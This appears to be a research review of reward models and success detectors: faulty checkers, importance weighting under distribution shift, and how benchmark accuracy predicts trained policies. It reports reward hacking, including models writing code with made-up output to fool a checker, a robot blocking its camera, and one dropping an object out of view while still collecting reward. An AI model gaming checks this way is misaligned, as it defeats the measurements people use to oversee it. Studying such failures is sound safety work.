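Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found the same contrast when they trained language models to add and subtract decimals. They planted faults in an exact answer checker. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the checker also accepted answers close to the correct one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and accuracy stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code followed by made-up output, and accuracy fell to near zero. The false-positive rate before training did not predict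 these outcomes.

Guan and colleagues made a similar comparison on robots by training policies on a detector's verdicts. As a control, they shuffled the verdicts among the true successes and among the true failures, which kept the number of errors but broke their link to particular episodes. In the most extreme of eight settings, the policy reached 75.8% success with the detector's own errors and 92.8% with the shuffled errors. The detector's own errors led to clearly more of the targeted failures in four settings, and the results in the other four were inconclusive.

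Random errors in a success detector can be harmful. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) added them to a detector that signals to a planner when a robot has finished a step. An error rate of 10% did no harm, but at higher rates false positives were much more harmful than false negatives, probably because the planner moved to the next step too early. False negatives may have looked mild because the errors were independent, so the detector could detect the success a moment later.

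Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a third kind of evidence in *CriticHack*. They trained a policy to open a cabinet's middle drawer, using Robometer's success score as the reward. Over five runs, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With the simulator's true reward, the rises were 13.9 and 1.6 points, respectively. Results were similar on a real arm, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and to 10.0% after training on the true reward.

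Standard tests of the detector missed this. They often report the AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. *TOPReward* (2026), for instance, reports 0.965 for its best detector on 150 successes and 129 failures. Changing the success rate alone leaves this figure unchanged, but changing the mixture of failures does not. On the drawer task Robometer's AUROC was 0.85 overall, but only 0.54 for successes against wrong-drawer failures. Those made up about 17% of failures, and the rest were easy to recognise:

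$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

If training eliminated every easy failure, the same detector's AUROC would fall to 0.54, barely better than chance.

### Refreshing the detector with the policy's states

VICE (Fu et al., 2018) keeps retraining the detector as the policy changes. The developer supplies only examples of success. In each round, the policy collects new states, the detector trains to distinguish the success examples from those states, and the policy trains on the updated reward. If the policy reaches a failure state that the detector scores highly, that state becomes a negative example in the next round.

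Fu and colleagues compared this with a fixed classifier trained on equal numbers of success examples and states from a random policy. Over five trials, the average final distance from the goal fell from 2.71 with the fixed classifier to 0.64 for a four-legged walker, and from 0.25 to 0.09 for an arm pushing an object. In a maze it fell from 0.35 to 0.20, a difference within the variation between trials.

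The drawback, as with GAIL's discriminator, is that the policy's successes also become negative examples. Suppose an ordinary classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy states, and can't tell the policy's successes from the examples. Its optimal score for a successful state is $1/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of policy states that are successful. This score falls from 0.95 when the share is 5% to 0.56 when it is 80%. VICE builds the policy's action probabilities into the classifier, so in theory the learned reward stays correct as the policy approaches the examples.

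Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, adapted VICE to real robots and added occasional questions to a person. They asked about the highest-scoring state since the previous question, because a policy can exploit only false positives. This worked better than asking about the most uncertain state. Each task used 80 success images and 25 to 75 questions. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

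| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Classifier with questions | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combined method adds only answers of "success" to the training data, because every policy state already counts as a negative. These answers make up for a weakness of VICE, which would otherwise treat those successes only as failures.

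### Assuming a success share

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture instead of as failures. If a share $\eta$ of them are successes, the loss on failures equals the loss from calling every policy state a failure, minus the part that comes from successes. The demonstrations provide an estimate of that part. With $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ as the losses for the labels "success" and "failure", the detector minimises

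$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\ell_1] + \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\ell_0] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\ell_0]\Big)$$

The true loss on failures can't be negative, but a flexible network can push the estimated loss below zero. The maximum limits this, though the actual algorithm allows the estimate to fall slightly below zero.

Xu and Denil point out that $\eta$ should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed and leave a better treatment to future work. In their object-lifting test, the detector classified everything as a failure when $\eta$ was low and as a success when it was high, and 0.5 worked best. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout.

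In the running example, suppose the value is fixed at 0.5. When 80% of the policy's states are successes, the best score for a successful state is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63, only slightly better than the ordinary classifier's 0.56. Early in training, when nearly every state is a failure, the detector is instead too lenient. If 5% of states are successes and they score 0.99, failures can score as high as 0.89 before the second term penalises them.

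In simulation, the method still came close to expert performance on lifting and clearly beat adversarial imitation on stacking, over five trials on each task. The detector accepted more of the policy's states as the policy improved, ending near half, the assumed share of successful states $\eta$. Xu and Denil take this as correct behaviour, but the loss pushes the accepted share towards $\eta$, so the match is weak evidence that half the states were successful.

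They also used the loss to decide when to trust an ordinary reward model. They trained a second network to recognise states that resembled the labelled ones, and set the reward to zero in all other states. Without this filter, one policy dropped the object while the gripper was out of the camera's view and kept collecting reward. Another blocked the camera so that no objects were visible. With the filter, the lifting policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

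All these methods need the demonstrated successes to resemble the policy's. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement for classifiers in general. Its method learns from two unlabelled sets with different known success shares, such as episodes from an early and a late policy. It also uses two small sets of the same kind from the target distribution to estimate the weights, which works even if both successes and failures look different there. The developer has to know the success share in each set, which is hard to estimate with a detector whose error rates may have changed.

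### Stricter thresholds and checks before training

The simplest way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model accepted too many failures when asked for a yes or no answer, so it counts an episode as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. If that probability were accurate for balanced data, an episode scoring 0.8 would be equally likely to be a success or a failure when the policy succeeds 20% of the time. The same threshold would reject many real successes if the policy's success rate were 80%.

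In Guan and colleagues' experiments, stricter thresholds raised the final success rate by 10.6 to 11.4 percentage points in three settings where the detector's scores separated successes from failures well. In a fourth setting, where the scores separated them less well, a threshold of 0.995 kept only about a third of the successes in the test images, and the final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. Checking accepted episodes from a second camera was more reliable, with final success rates of 93.8% to 97.4% across all eight settings, compared with 75.6% to 96.4% for the original detector. A second view adds information, so it can change the ranking of episodes, which a threshold cannot do.

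Testing on more varied failures would also help. *FailBench* (2026) combines 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, because most earlier benchmarks cover one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tests detectors only on simulated episodes that the robot had already marked as successful, because that is where false positives cause harm. It creates failures by disturbing the scene so that the robot misses, instead of flipping labels, since a detector could learn the flipping rule without learning what a failure looks like.

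Luo and colleagues propose a check to predict which kinds of failure training will make more common. Before training a policy, the developer runs it 120 to 512 times, labels the outcomes and compares the average reward of each kind of failure with the average over all the outcomes it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training should make it more common. On the drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all episodes. The check therefore predicted that both successes and wrong-drawer failures would increase, and both did. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them the check was done before training.

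They also repaired the reward without labels. After each simulated episode, they moved every object the instruction didn't mention back to where it started, rendered the images again and scored those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward, and the success rate rose by 14.1 points while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. The policies kept this advantage on the real arm, but the method requires training in a simulator where the developer can move the objects back.

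## Comparisons with ordinary training and with a few target labels

A developer worried about distribution shift can reweight old labels or align features, but putting the same effort into tuning an ordinary reward model or labelling some target examples is hard to beat. Importance weights can lose all their effect in a network that fits its training data perfectly. In large benchmarks with equal tuning, methods designed for shift rarely did much better than ordinary training. In the most useful comparison for reward models, labels from the target dataset raised accuracy on helpfulness data by about eight points, while the best method without target data raised it by about one and a half.

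### How weights fade during training

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs classified more images as dogs. After hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data), the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

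The same thing happened with 5% of the training labels flipped, because the network memorised the wrong labels too. It also happened with BERT on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the most extreme weights lasted over 100 epochs there, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

A small example shows the mechanism. Put one training example of each class on a line, at −1 and +1, and give the one at −1 a weight of 100. Let the model's score be $a(x-b)$, so that $b$ is the boundary between the classes and $a$ is the slope. For well-classified examples the usual log loss is close to an exponential, so training minimises

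$$100\,e^{-a(1+b)} + e^{-a(1-b)}$$

For a slope of $a$, the best boundary is $b = \ln(100)/2a$, or $2.3/a$. At a slope of 5 it is at 0.46, almost halfway from the midpoint to the lighter example. At a slope of 50 it is at 0.046. Since both examples are on the correct side, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so training keeps steepening it. The boundary therefore moves back toward the midpoint, where it would have been without weights.

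Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For linear models on separable data (data that some boundary classifies perfectly), training converges to the boundary with the largest margin, whatever the weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, using whole-number weights as an example. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including three copies of it, and copies don't move the largest-margin boundary, though deleting examples can. Byrd and Lipton found that a network trained on fewer cats classified more images as dogs, and that weighting the remaining cats more heavily did not correct this.

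An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. In the example, a penalty that held the slope at 5 would keep the boundary at 0.46. Byrd and Lipton object that the size of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the shift. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the slope and didn't help. Batch normalisation preserved some of the effect in a residual network, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

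Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the image experiment on a smaller scale, and the weights lost their effect by about epoch 230. The L2 penalty helped only when the classes were balanced, not on the imbalanced data that weights are supposed to correct.

The Bradley–Terry loss has the same exponential tail, with the winner's lead in place of the distance from the boundary. The effect of weights on preference pairs should therefore fade if the reward model ranks every training pair correctly and training continues. Reward models often train for only one to three epochs on noisy comparisons, so training may stop well before that point. This fading could help explain why OCRM's win rate showed no trend as its weights became stronger, but only if its reward models fitted nearly all their training pairs.

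### Whether the fading is inevitable

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to regression and to weights that change during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than training examples, where each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. Weights change only the multiples, so training can only reach points that equal the starting parameters plus a combination of the inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, only one of these points fits every example exactly, so all weightings that reduce the training error to zero end at the same model.

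Zhai and colleagues prove that the same holds approximately for very wide neural networks, as long as each example's weight settles at a positive value. They also show that a weak L2 penalty doesn't help. If the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the model's predictions differ from those of the unweighted model by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Weights can therefore matter much only if the penalty makes the model fit its training data noticeably worse. The theory assumes training runs to convergence, so it doesn't cover early stopping.

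Wang and colleagues reply that the loss function is to blame. They replace its exponential tail with one that shrinks more slowly, such as $1/m$, where $m$ is how far the example's score lies on the correct side. In the two-point example the loss becomes

$$\frac{100}{a(1+b)} + \frac{1}{a(1-b)}$$

and the best boundary is 0.82 at any slope, so further training doesn't undo the weighting.

The experiments used images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and photographs of faces in four groups of unequal size. When all networks trained until they fitted every training example, the new loss with importance weights beat the usual loss with weights by as much as 9 percentage points. Stopping training early improved results for both losses, and the new loss then had a statistically significant advantage only on the cat and dog images.

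In the setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, the best weight for the new loss is roughly the cube of the usual weight, the density ratio, so a tenfold imbalance needs a weight of about 1,000. In their experiments they used powers of 1.5 and 2, the largest that kept training stable. OCRM instead flattened its weights by raising them to the power of 0.001. The exponent is a hyperparameter in both methods, and neither version of the weights gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss.

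### Dynamic importance weighting

Dynamic importance weighting, introduced in 2020, estimates weights afresh on every small batch of training data. It needs a small labelled set from the target. In the simplest version, each step has three parts:

1. Compute the current model's loss on a batch of training examples and on a batch of labelled target examples.
2. Choose weights for the training examples so that their weighted losses are distributed like the target losses, using kernel mean matching.
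3. Update the model on the weighted training batch.

Reducing each example to its loss avoids estimating densities of whole images. Lodkaew and colleagues' IW-DPO, described earlier, applies the same idea to preference pairs. The drawback is having to solve an optimisation problem to convergence at every step. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead take a single gradient step from each example's previous weight. They also allow other estimators, including KLIEP and least-squares fitting.

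The table gives accuracy on two of their tests. In the first, half of the ten clothing classes were 50 times rarer in training than the rest. The second used ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, with 40% of the training labels wrong. The last column uses the KLIEP version.

| Test | Labelled target images | Trained on those alone | Trained on all source data, no weights | Original dynamic weights | Accelerated weights |
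|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare clothing classes | 100 | 65.6% | – | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet with wrong labels | 20,000 | 11.6% | 57.7% | too slow to run | 65.9% |

The accelerated version cut training time per epoch by 20% to 75% on small datasets and by over 95% on ImageNet. It also needed fewer target labels. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 40% of the labels were wrong. With ten labelled target images, the accelerated version reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for the original method. With 1,000, the figures were 87.1% and 85.4%.

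These results are consistent with the theory of fading. Zhai and colleagues' theorem requires weights to stay positive, but under label noise both versions give mislabelled images weights close to zero, which is almost the same as deleting them. Ten target labels may be enough here because mislabelled images tend to have high losses, and a few clean images show what a normal loss looks like. A policy that writes new kinds of response creates a different problem, because the old labels are correct but cover the wrong responses.

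The experiments also don't compare weighting with an obvious alternative, training on all the source data and then fine-tuning on the labelled target images. Without that comparison, the ImageNet result shows that 20,000 clean labels are useful, but not that weighting is the best way to use them.

### Benchmarks with equal tuning

In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a set of seven image-classification datasets in which the test images come from a domain absent from training. They re-ran many published methods for this problem, including domain-adversarial training, and gave each the same number of random trials to find good settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average.

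WILDS, released soon afterwards, contains distribution shifts that arise in practice, such as a shift to data from new hospitals. Zhai and colleagues summarise the results on both benchmarks, writing that reweighting and related robust methods did no better than ordinary training in most cases, even with early stopping.

The methods in these comparisons had no unlabelled target data. An extension of WILDS in late 2021 added such data for eight datasets and tested domain-adversarial training, self-training and self-supervised pretraining, which also had only limited success. The networks in both benchmarks are now old and small, so the results are better evidence about how to run a comparison than about how the methods would perform on a current reward model.

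Part of the problem is choosing a method's settings. DomainBed compared choosing them by testing on held-out data from the training domains, on a whole held-out training domain, or on labelled target data. A developer with no target labels can't use the third option, so its results serve as an upper limit on what tuning can achieve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

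Later experiments show how much settings can matter. When Wang and colleagues tuned a rival loss within its published ranges, it scored 58.6% on cats and dogs. After a wider search, it scored about 10 points more and beat their own method. Fang and colleagues used the same clothing-image dataset and estimator in two tests, but set the step size for the weights to 0.0001 in one and 0.1 in the other. A developer would need labelled target data to know which step size to use, and could also train on that data.

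### Reward models tested on other preference datasets

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, from May 2026, applies this kind of comparison to reward models. It studies weak-to-strong learning, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. This setup models people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

The study uses three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model of 1 or 1.7 billion parameters on half of a dataset's labels and used it to label the other half. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those new labels and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the same group. They used no target data for training or tuning.

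Some models that scored well on their source dataset did much worse on another. Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, not much better than guessing. Qwen3-8B was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with a small model's labels and an extra loss that encourages confident predictions. It scored 89.2% on that dataset, higher than the 88.1% it reached with the dataset's own labels, but 63.2% on Anthropic Harmless, slightly below the small model.

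The datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Some datasets record human choices, while UltraFeedback uses ratings from GPT-4. Some of the shift is therefore probably concept shift, which unlabelled data can't correct.

The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, keeps the reward model's features close to those of the pretrained model it started from. For a pair of responses $a$ and $b$, training minimises

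$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p) + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{a,b\}} \frac{1}{d\,|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \big\|h_t(y) - h_t^{\text{ref}}(y)\big\|^2$$

Here $q$ is the small model's probability that $a$ is better, and $p$ is the large model's. The $d$-dimensional vectors $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ are last-layer representations of token $t$, the first from the model being trained and the second from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The copy adds about 14% to training time.

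ANCHOR was the best of four methods, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons. That count overstates ANCHOR's advantage, partly because it often includes the same result twice. Two of the five measures for each training run are identical to two others unless the large model scores below its teacher on the source dataset. The paper's two results tables also disagree in a few places, and recomputing the measures from the accuracy table lowers the count to 36. On target accuracy alone, ANCHOR was best in 11 of 24 transfers.

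In one transfer, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, Qwen3-8B trained with ANCHOR scored 56.8%, below the 59.4% scored by the small model that had labelled its data. Changing the strength of the anchor or the layer it applied to didn't fix this. Better labels would not have fixed it either, since Qwen3-8B scored only 58.4% when trained on HelpSteer3's own labels.

Some of ANCHOR's benefit comes simply from limiting how far training moves the model. The researchers tested ordinary ways of limiting this movement with Llama trained on HelpSteer3. The table gives the gain over the small model in percentage points.

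| Training | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Fewer trainable parameters | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on parameter changes | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Averaged over the two targets, the penalty on parameter changes achieved about 70% of ANCHOR's improvement over ordinary training. With only an unregularised baseline for comparison, all of ANCHOR's improvement would have appeared to come from anchoring. But ordinary regularisation doesn't reliably improve accuracy. With Qwen trained on the same dataset, early stopping and fewer trainable parameters each lowered accuracy on both targets.

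### What target labels buy

The same study also trained the 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset's own labels, which shows how much target labels improve accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training fell below training on the target's own labels. Each figure is an average over 12 transfers, calculated from the study's accuracies.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
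|---|---|---|
| Source dataset, its own labels | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Source dataset, small model's labels | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| Source dataset, small model's labels, with ANCHOR | 8.2 | 2.7 |

On helpfulness, ANCHOR made up for the small model's labelling errors but closed almost none of the gap caused by the change of dataset. On essays, DIAL similarly closed less than a fifth of the gap to target labels. Target labels helped less on harmlessness, and in one case they lowered the score. Llama scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF after training on a different dataset, but only 89.3% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

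These models used thousands of target labels, so they don't show how much a few would help. The best evidence on that comes from Singh and colleagues' robot experiments in the previous section, where at most 75 answers from a person raised VICE's success rate on the mug task from 0% to 100%. Labels for the same number of randomly chosen states would probably have helped less, because the robot requested labels only for the states that its classifier scored highest.

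A reward model could also use a few target labels without retraining if they are included as examples in its input. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove that a simple transformer can remain wrong about a new person whose preferences differ from those in the training data, however many of that person's choices are in its input.

The reason is that the average choice levels off as preferences get stronger. Suppose every pair differs by one unit of some quality, and a person's score for that unit is $\theta$. The average choice, counting +1 for the better item and −1 for the other, is $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 for $\theta = 1$ and 0.96 for $\theta = 4$. The transformer multiplies this average by a fixed number. If that number is right for a person with $\theta = 1$, the model estimates $\theta$ as 2.1 for a person whose true value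 is 4. It then predicts that this person chooses the better item 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

Sun and colleagues add response times, since people choose faster when their preference is strong, and prove that this removes the error. Their proof covers only a transformer with one layer of linear attention, although they describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible. Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the same choices would recover $\theta$ in this example, so the result is not a reason to avoid collecting a few target comparisons.

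A developer with too few target labels to train on can still use them to detect a large failure on the target. If two reward models disagree on 20% of target pairs, about 125 labelled pairs are enough for an eight-point difference in accuracy to exceed two standard errors, but a one-point difference takes about 8,000. ANCHOR gained 0.9 points on average over all 24 transfers, so finding out whether it beats ordinary training on that target would take enough labels to train a reward model there directly.

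## Judging adapted reward models by the policies they train

Most of the comparisons so far scored reward models by pairwise accuracy, which can be a poor guide to the policy a reward model will produce. Yang and colleagues, who developed CausalRM, also trained a policy with PPO against each of their maths reward models. The table shows both kinds of result. The first two columns of figures are averages over five datasets not used in training. The last column shows how often the reward fell when the researchers replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one.

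| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy, new datasets | Policy's accuracy, new datasets | Pairwise accuracy, MATH | Policy's accuracy, MATH | Reward fell after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 80.0% | – | 53.3% | – |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% | 60.2% | 50.1% | 65% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% | 56.2% | 55.6% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% | 58.0% | 24.9% | 29% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 86% |

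On the new datasets, the pairwise accuracies of the standard model, GoalRM and InfoRM are within a point of each other, but the policies trained with them differ by up to 39 points. On MATH, the standard model had the highest pairwise accuracy of the four models, but its policy ended up worse than before training.

InfoRM's policy learned to write unfinished solutions that left out the boxed final answer. One of its samples ended in program code with no answer. The automatic checker marks such a solution wrong even if the working is right, so the 49.9% reflects both bad maths and bad formatting. In either case, the reward model failed to penalise solutions that didn't meet the task's requirements.

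Results on the test pairs did little to reveal this. Each pair matched a correct solution with an incorrect one, both written by an older model, CodeLlama-7B. Two such solutions usually differ in their working as well as their answers, so a reward model can rank many pairs correctly even if its scores depend little on the final answer. The edit test changes only the final answer, and it puts the four reward models in the same order as their policies. With only four models, that could be luck (the chance is 1 in 24), but the test is easy to run and worth copying.

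Yang and colleagues trained InfoRM with a weight of 0.1 on the KL penalty that narrows its features, as its developers recommend. CausalRM's equivalent weight was 0.001. A smaller weight might have prevented the collapse, so the result is not conclusive evidence against InfoRM.

### A 99% accurate reward model with a terrible optimum

Pairwise accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs. Training pushes a policy toward the responses that score highest, so a few overrated responses can matter more than everything the reward model gets right.

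Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely at first, with true qualities of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The reward model scores 995 of them exactly right but gives the five worst a score of 1.1. It misranks each of those five against the 995 others and ties them with each other. That makes 4,985 errors in 499,500 pairs, so its accuracy is 99.0%.

The policy that maximises this reward writes only the five worst responses. Its regret, which is the true quality it loses compared with the best possible policy, is 0.997 out of a possible 0.999. Milder optimisation does well for a while:

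| Selection | Chance of choosing one of the five | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One random response | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| Best of 16 | 8% | 0.87 |
| Best of 100 | 39% | 0.60 |
| Best of 1,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves similarly. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the ideal policy writes one of the five bad responses 12% of the time, and at 0.02 it does so 97% of the time.

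A much less accurate reward model can be harmless. If it puts the 447 worst responses in random order below the rest and scores the rest correctly, its accuracy is only 90%, but it still gives the best response the highest score.

A reward model with high enough accuracy is guaranteed to give its top score to a good response. If the top-scoring response has a true quality below 0.9, more than 100 better responses must rank below it, so a model that misranks at most 100 pairs will always give its top score to a response with a quality of at least 0.9. But misranking so few pairs requires an accuracy of 99.98%. With a million possible responses, the required accuracy would be 99.99998%, and language models have far more than a million possible responses.

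Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, they showed that some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regularising the policy towards its starting point does not remove the problem. These are worst-case results, so they do not establish how often ordinary training produces such a reward model.

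### Accurate rewards that barely teach

A reward model can also fail without misranking anything. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while variance depends on how much higher.

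If a policy writes two answers equally often, policy-gradient training moves it towards the higher-scoring one at a rate proportional to the gap between their scores, so training is a hundred times slower with a gap of 0.01 than with a gap of 1. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly if most of its score range separates ordinary answers from gibberish that the policy never writes.

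Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast because it gives one good response a very high score. This second proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every possible response, which no language model has.

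Their experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and treated the scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the starting policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' responses. They built a sixth by compressing the true reward's score gaps without changing its rankings. They put all six on a common scale. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

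| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Policies trained on the compressed model gained true reward much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward did worse than training on one of the learned models. With longer training, the policies trained on learned models levelled off sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell.

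Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to improve a policy. They acknowledge that the correlation with accuracy isn't always negative. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

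The first and third rows matter most for adapted reward models. Training on the policy's own responses raised accuracy on those responses by 7 points but lowered it on UltraFeedback by 13, so a developer who judged this adaptation on a fixed benchmark would have rejected it.

Adaptation can change the variance too. MetaRM's wider score gaps could speed up training, while a penalty for sensitivity to length might narrow the gaps and slow training, even if it removes a real bias. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues more broadly that ranking accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect policy training in different ways.

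### How well benchmarks predict policies

Benchmark developers have started to check their scores against the performance of trained policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses, compared with 2,985 prompts and 5,970 responses in RewardBench. It reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

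LMArena trained policies with DPO and had people vote on the results. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that accuracy predicted the votes better than the other preference metrics tested, and that maths was the most predictive single subject. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues, but DPO uses a reward model only to pick winning and losing responses. The size of the score gaps doesn't affect that choice, so low variance can't slow the training.

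*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human prompts and is harder than the original RewardBench, with reward models scoring about 20 points lower. Scores on it correlate strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling. They are useful but not sufficient for predicting PPO results, because policies performed worse when the reward model and the policy were trained from different base models.

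Razin and colleagues similarly found that the best reward model depended on the policy when they trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance with every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not in the true reward.

Fudan NLP Lab, which built the RMB benchmark, found that a reward model's accuracy at picking the best response from a list predicted its usefulness better than its accuracy at ranking pairs. The 1,000-response example suggests why. The reward model there ranks about 99% of pairs correctly, but it would choose one of the terrible responses from about 8% of lists of 16.

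### Training on the policy's own candidates

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) shows a benchmark and a practical result moving in opposite directions. The study built reward models for image captions by training a single linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model. The smallest had 2,048 trainable parameters. The training pairs needed no annotators because each matched a caption from the web with an altered copy, for example one in which a red fence had become blue.

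They first trained two such models on different quarters of the same altered captions. The two had nearly the same overall score on one benchmark, 59.7% and 60.3%, but their rewards were quite different. On another benchmark, the second model was 6.4 points better at spotting hallucinations and 6.6 points worse on reasoning.

Next they drew the pairs from the policy's own responses instead. The policy generated 16 candidates for each prompt, which were labelled automatically. They checked captions with CHAIR, which detects mentions of objects that aren't in the image, and compared answers to questions with the known answers. This gave 3,462 pairs, each with a good and a bad response.

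Without selection, 37% of the policy's captions mentioned an absent object, averaged over four tests. Choosing the best of 16 captions with a reward model trained on altered captions gave 40%, which was no improvement. Choosing with the retrained reward model lowered the rate to 32%, and perfect selection would have lowered it to 8%. On captioning prompts left out of its training, the retrained model still cut the rate by 4.1 percentage points.

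The retrained model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a standard benchmark, fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The paper's abstract describes the model as scoring lower on every reward benchmark, which is slightly overstated, because its accuracy on the reasoning part of a third benchmark rose from 53.3% to 53.9%. With a larger backbone, continuing to train the old reward model on the new pairs raised VL-RewardBench accuracy by one point, so better selection does not have to lower benchmark accuracy.

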